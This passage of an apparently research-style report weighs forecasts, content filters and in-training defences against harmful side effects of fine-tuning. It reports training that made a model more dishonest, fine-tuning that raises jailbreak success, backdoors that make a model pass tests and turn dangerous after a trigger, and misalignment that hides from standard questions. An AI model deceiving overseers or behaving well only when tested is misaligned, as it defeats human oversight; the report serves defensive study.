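| Internal features (Bhalla and colleagues) | Changes on the dataset's own prompts | R² 0.9 and 0.58 | 0 | None known |
| Distance (Li and colleagues) | Harm in groups of about 20 prompts | Correlation −0.73 | 0 | Best layer |
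| Teacher's vector (Blank and colleagues) | Preferences for 16 animals | Correlation 0.752 | 0 | None known |
| MDF (Wang and colleagues) | Rates of hidden preferences | Average error 28 points | 31 for no change | Strength of the vector |
| MDF (Wang and colleagues) | Rates of unsafe answers | Average error 4.0 points | 4.2 for no change | Strength of the vector |

The scores use different measures, but we can roughly compare some of them by estimating how often each method would rank two cases correctly. AUROC already measures this for pairs with different outcomes. If forecasts and outcomes are jointly normal, Liu and colleagues' correlation of 0.45 corresponds to about 65%, the same as Chen and colleagues' best prompted reader. The correlations of 0.741 and 0.752 both correspond to about 77%, close to the combined forecaster's 80%.

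The tasks weren't equally hard, though. Blank and colleagues' method needed the teacher's secret instruction, and the changes that Sun and colleagues predicted came mostly from the model refusing less. The combined forecaster was tested most realistically, on models and datasets that its developers had held back, but it used results from earlier training runs as well as reading the data.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 57% is the strongest result in the table for identifying a side effect in ordinary-looking text, but no internal method in the table was tested on the same task.

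### How to settle the question on DSSE-1

Ye and colleagues mention trait directions, internal features and MDF as ways to screen training data, but they score only readers on their collection. Comparing readers with methods that use model internals would take little computing power, because the starting model is small and its weights are public.

A researcher could extract a trait direction for each of the eight behaviours, calculate every dataset's projection difference along each direction, and forecast the behaviour with the highest result. The scores would first need adjusting against ordinary datasets, since Sun and colleagues found that value directions share a large general component. The researcher should choose the layer and make this adjustment on one part of the collection, then keep both fixed for the rest. The forecasts should be compared with always naming the most common target,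 losing composure under criticism. That target accounts for 1,279 of the 6,575 datasets, so this baseline would score 19%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

The most informative datasets are the roughly 1,300 whose target all three readers missed. If trait directions identified the target for many of these, that would suggest the activations contain information that readers can't get from the text. New readers should try the same datasets, because some of the original misses were probably bad luck. If they did as well as the trait directions, the directions would have shown no advantage.

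Differences between models would provide an even clearer test. A reader who sees only the text has to make the same forecast for every model, but activations can differ between models. Among the datasets that no reader identified, 47% failed to affect at least one of the five other models. An internal method that predicted which models would be affected would be doing something no reader can do from the text alone.

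Success on DSSE-1 still might not carry over to customers' data. The selection process favoured datasets that were difficult for readers, but did not also favour ones that were difficult for trait directions, so the test would favour internal methods. Some of the datasets also came from procedures that used the small model's calculations, and researchers should score those separately. To find out which approach works better in practice, researchers would need to fine-tune models on datasets that nobody had selected for their side effects, including many with none, and record both kinds of forecast before training.

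## What forecasts can do for fine-tuning providers

A company that sells fine-tuning trains models on thousands of customers' datasets that nobody selected for their side effects. Forecasters have had little practice with this kind of data. In OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer builds a dataset, uploads it, starts a training job and evaluates the result. OpenAI then serves the model from its own computers, so the customer never handles the weights.

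The guide also advises customers to set up their tests before they invest in fine-tuning. Those tests will usually cover only the customer's own task, such as sorting invoices. The provider can test every model for other behaviour, but it knows less than the customer about what the data is for.

### What providers check now

According to Microsoft's documentation as of March 2025, Azure automatically scans uploaded fine-tuning data before training, and the job fails if the scan finds harmful content above a set severity level. In that case, the customer pays nothing and receives a message identifying the problem, such as hate, self-harm or violence. After training, Azure tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

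According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. Customers on its public forum also quote an error message about training files with too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies. In one thread, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer ran every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none, but OpenAI still rejected the file. The company apparently applies a stricter or different test to training files. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) adds a third kind of check, moderation of the model's answers while people use it.

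Content filters and tests of the finished model do not forecast side effects. A filter checks for harmful text, and a list of outdated bird names contains none. Even insecure code can get through. Betley and colleagues could fine-tune GPT-4o only through OpenAI's service, so their 6,000 examples of it evidently passed the checks in place at the time. Tests of the finished model can find side effects that the filter missed, but only if they include questions that elicit them.

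### Business skills and dishonesty

Developers face the same problem with their own data. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, part of the training of the previous model, Opus 4.7, focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents, meaning other programs that try to cheat the model. Anthropic discovered that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty.

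Anthropic says it monitors how different training environments affect alignment, so it found the problem by studying training it had already done. It doesn't say how large the effect was. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's measures of honesty, but the two models differ in other ways too, so the improvement doesn't show how much dishonesty this training caused.

Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8 and lost some of what it had taught. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Andon Labs found no clear instances of the concerning behaviour it had seen in other recent models, but Opus 4.8 also earned less:

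| Effort setting | Opus 4.7's final balance | Opus 4.8's final balance |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi suspects that the removal also explains why the model resists prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) less well than Opus 4.7. Anthropic reports this decline but doesn't attribute it to the removal.

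With a forecast of dishonesty, Anthropic would have known to test for it before release. Forecasts for each part of the training might have been more useful, because Anthropic could have kept any part that caused no harm. But forecasts for each part might not have helped if the model became a better negotiator partly by learning to mislead people.

### Safeguards after ordinary fine-tuning

Ordinary customer data can also make a model easier to misuse. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes an early demonstration in which ten openly harmful examples were enough to override many of a model's safeguards, for $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The researchers also weakened safeguards with examples that moderation tools did not flag.

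Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, looked for the effect in data from ordinary professions. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on six datasets and stopped each run at the same training loss. They then attacked the models with three automated methods that search for wording to get around a refusal. These are the average success rates:

| Training data | Successful attacks |
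|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.8% |
| Electrical engineering | 20.0% |
| General instructions | 20.4% |
| Law | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% |
| First harmful dataset | 42.5% |
| Second harmful dataset | 61.7% |

All four harmless datasets raised the rate slightly. The published percentages are consistent with 80 harmful requests per method, or 240 attacks on each model, which would mean that 45 attacks succeeded against the starting model and 52 against the model trained on legal data. Chance could easily produce a difference of seven. In Fraser and colleagues' repeated runs on ordinary instructions, safety fell substantially every time, which is much stronger evidence that harmless data can weaken safeguards.

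Pandey and colleagues also looked for properties of the data that a provider could measure before training. Prompt toxicity and response length each had a rank correlation of about 0.71 with attack success. The reported significance levels fit 18 data points, apparently three attack methods for each of six fine-tuned models. But there are only six datasets, and a rank correlation across six independent cases has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Toxicity also mainly separates the two harmful datasets from the others, which a content filter could already do. The researchers leave testing whether this kind of data screening can predict vulnerability to future work.

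### Five decisions with different requirements

A provider could use a forecast to refuse a job, remove some examples, choose which behaviours to test, require a pilot run or add protection during training. A forecast that is good enough for one of these decisions may be useless for another.

To refuse a job fairly, the provider needs an accurate probability that this particular dataset will produce a harmful model, and it should be able to explain the refusal. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, customers complain that OpenAI rejected data they believed complied with its rules and didn't tell them why. One objects to spending time and money on a dataset only to have it blocked a month later. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a model failed OpenAI's tests after training on a dataset that had passed before with the same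 settings. A reply says OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. These are individual complaints and don't show how often OpenAI makes such mistakes.

Removing examples is less disruptive for the customer than refusing the job, and projection onto trait directions can score each row for this purpose. But the provider would be changing a product that the customer designed, possibly for no benefit. When Chen and colleagues removed selected rows from a dataset for GPT-4.1, removing the same number at random worked better.

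Forecasts of specific behaviours are most useful for choosing tests, because a wrong forecast leads only to an unnecessary test. Judges that read the data predict the right behaviour often enough to help with this choice. For pilot runs, the provider needs only a ranking of datasets by risk, so that it can try the riskiest first. Chen and colleagues' combined forecaster would suit this purpose, because it is better at spotting hazardous datasets than at predicting their specific effects.

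### One harmful job in a hundred

Harmful jobs are probably rare, and this limits what a provider can do with a warning. Suppose that it receives 10,000 jobs a year and 1% of them, or 100, would produce a harmful model. A screen flags 80% of the harmful jobs and 10% of the harmless ones. (All the figures in this example are invented.) It will flag 80 harmful jobs and 990 harmless ones, so the share of flagged jobs that are harmful is

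80 / (80 + 990) = 7.5%.

The screen finds most of the harmful jobs, but more than nine in ten of its warnings are false. False alarms matter most because there are 99 harmless jobs for every harmful one. Catching every harmful job would raise the share of correct warnings to only 9%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 14%.

Whether the provider should act on such a warning depends on what the action costs. Suppose the provider loses $5,000 for each harmful model that reaches users and $1,000 for each harmless job it turns away, and an extra round of tests costs $100. The tests catch 90% of harmful models and wrongly fail 2% of harmless ones.

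| Policy | Harmful models stopped | Harmless jobs lost | Cost of tests | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every flagged job | 80 | 990 | $0 | −$590,000 |
| Test every flagged job | 72 | 20 | $107,000 | $233,000 |
| Test every job | 90 | 198 | $1,000,000 | −$748,000 |

A provider saves money if it uses the screen to decide which customers' models to test, but loses money if it uses the same screen to refuse customers. Testing also makes a later refusal much easier to defend, because 72 of the 92 models that fail the tests (78%) are harmful.

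The screen is less useful when the harm is very large. Testing the unflagged jobs as well would stop 18 more harmful models at an extra cost of about $1.07 million, or about $60,000 for each one stopped. If a harmful model would cost more than that, the provider should test every job, and the forecast could only help it decide what to test for.

These invented rates are also better than any forecaster has achieved on realistic data. They correspond to an AUROC of 0.93 if the scores of harmful and harmless jobs follow bell curves of equal width, while the best result on Chen and colleagues' benchmark was 0.80. With an AUROC of 0.80, a screen that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless jobs would find only about 47% of the harmful ones, and 4.5% of its warnings would be correct. Testing the flagged jobs would still save nearly $90,000. On the benchmark itself, where 22% of the answers were yes, 57%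 of the same screen's warnings would be correct, so a provider shouldn't expect a forecaster's published precision to hold for its own customers' jobs.

The calculation also assumes that customers aren't trying to fool the provider. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* warns that an attacker can use innocuous-looking data to train a model that behaves well in tests and becomes dangerous only after a secret trigger. Both the screen and the extra tests could miss such a job.

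### Protection during training

Instead of predicting which datasets are harmful, a provider could change the training so that side effects are less likely whatever the data contains. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several ways of doing this. The abstract that Kaczér and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026 lists four:

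- **A KL penalty** adds a term to the loss that grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from those of the starting model.
- **A feature-distance penalty** does the same for the model's activations.
- **Preventive steering** adds an "evil" persona vector to the activations during training. The vector already makes bad responses more probable, so training has less reason to change the weights in that direction. The researchers take it away when training ends.
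- **Interleaving** mixes ordinary, harmless conversations into the customer's data.

The full paper adds inoculation prompting, with a system prompt that tells the model it is an evil, malicious assistant.

The researchers also developed a better way to choose the conversations for interleaving. They take several models that are already misaligned from training on other datasets and measure how surprising each model finds a harmless answer. The usual measure of surprise is perplexity, which rises with the average loss per token. The score for a conversation is

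s = (M − A) / (A + ε),

where M is the average loss of the misaligned models, A is the loss of an aligned model, and ε is a small constant that prevents extreme scores when A is close to zero. Suppose, ignoring ε, that an aligned model has a loss of 1.0 on two answers, one about returning a lost wallet and one about boiling rice, and that the misaligned models have losses of 1.4 and 1.05. The scores are 0.4 and 0.05, so the method would choose the wallet. (These figures are invented.) A model that turned malicious would do badly on such examples, so including them makes malice a poor way to lower the loss. The method also drops refusals, because they made the model's answers to general questions less coherent.

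Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. They tested for emergent misalignment with the usual eight questions, each in three formats. To check whether the defences interfere with harmless learning, they also taught models an artificial algebra in which symbols such as + and × swap meanings. In a second harmless task, they improved a smaller model's mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers, averaged over the four harmful datasets, and the accuracy on the two harmless tasks. Interleaving added 5% to the data.

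| Defence | Misaligned, 7B | Misaligned, 32B | Swapped algebra | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 30.3% | 34% | 91% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 88% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8% | Not reported | 34% | Not reported |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 0.6% | 35% | 38% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 4.5% | 36% | 91% |
| Random interleaving | 2.2% | 5.2% | 34% | 91% |
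| Selected interleaving | 1.0% | 4.5% | 36% | Not reported |

With the KL penalty, the model scored 0.3% on the swapped algebra, the same as the untrained model, so it had not learned the task at all. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty than without it. Preventive steering gave the best protection in both models, but when it was used during reinforcement learning at the same strength as elsewhere, accuracy in mathematics fell from 66% before training to 38%.

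Kaczér and colleagues prefer selected interleaving, which reduced misalignment in the smaller model by 94% on average and did not impair any of the harmless tasks they tried. It also takes little compute, because the provider can score the pool of conversations once and reuse the best ones for every customer, and each job then needs only 5% more training. The selection still worked when the customer's data was insecure code, although the misaligned models used for the selection had been trained only on the legal, medical and security data.

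Selected interleaving had a smaller advantage in the larger model, where it did only slightly better than random interleaving and worse than the KL penalty. Each misalignment rate comes from a single training run. The researchers chose the strength of each defence after trying several on the smaller model, then reused those settings on the larger one, so the larger model's results are the fairer test.

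### Protecting every job instead

If interleaving can protect every job with 5% more training, a provider may have little reason to forecast which jobs need it. The provider applies it to all jobs, so it never turns a customer away over a false alarm and doesn't have to foresee what a dataset will teach. Stopping training early may offer similar protection. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models master the insecure-code task before they become misaligned, so a provider could stop between those two points.

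However, these defences mostly target misalignment that developers already know about. Preventive steering needs a vector for a named trait, and the selection of conversations relies on models that have become broadly malicious. A model that responds as if it were living in the nineteenth century isn't malicious, and its loss on the selected conversations might be no higher than on other text. Nobody has reported whether these defences would have kept Opus 4.7 honest. The KL penalty is more general because it penalises any change, but it can therefore prevent the customer's model from learning an unusual task.

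Interleaving also does almost nothing to stop the model from learning the behaviour in the customer's own data. After training on bad medical advice, the smaller model gave misaligned answers to 52% of new medical questions, with or without selected interleaving. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success because they want a defence that doesn't interfere with what the customer is trying to teach. A provider would still need a content filter or a judge to detect that the advice is dangerous.

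A more serious objection is that protection may hide misalignment without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after common interventions, including later fine-tuning on harmless data and inoculation prompting, models can give good answers to standard questions but misbehave when a prompt contains cues from the original training data. Kaczér and colleagues used the standard questions, so their low rates of misalignment don't rule this out. A company that trained a model on insecure code and then used it for programming would supply such cues every day.

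Forecasts could help with both problems. A provider could use interleaving on every job and reserve stronger methods, such as preventive steering, for the datasets a forecaster ranks as most hazardous. A judge that has read the data could also write test prompts that resemble it, which standard questions do not.

Researchers could measure how much providers would still need forecasts by repeating the training runs in Ye and colleagues' collection with selected interleaving. Each dataset has about 150 rows, so an extra 5% would be only seven or eight conversations, and researchers should try larger amounts too. If interleaving removed nearly all the side effects, including the nineteenth-century persona, a provider could rely on it for most jobs and use forecasts mainly to choose tests. If it removed only the malicious ones, the provider would still need some way to anticipate the others.
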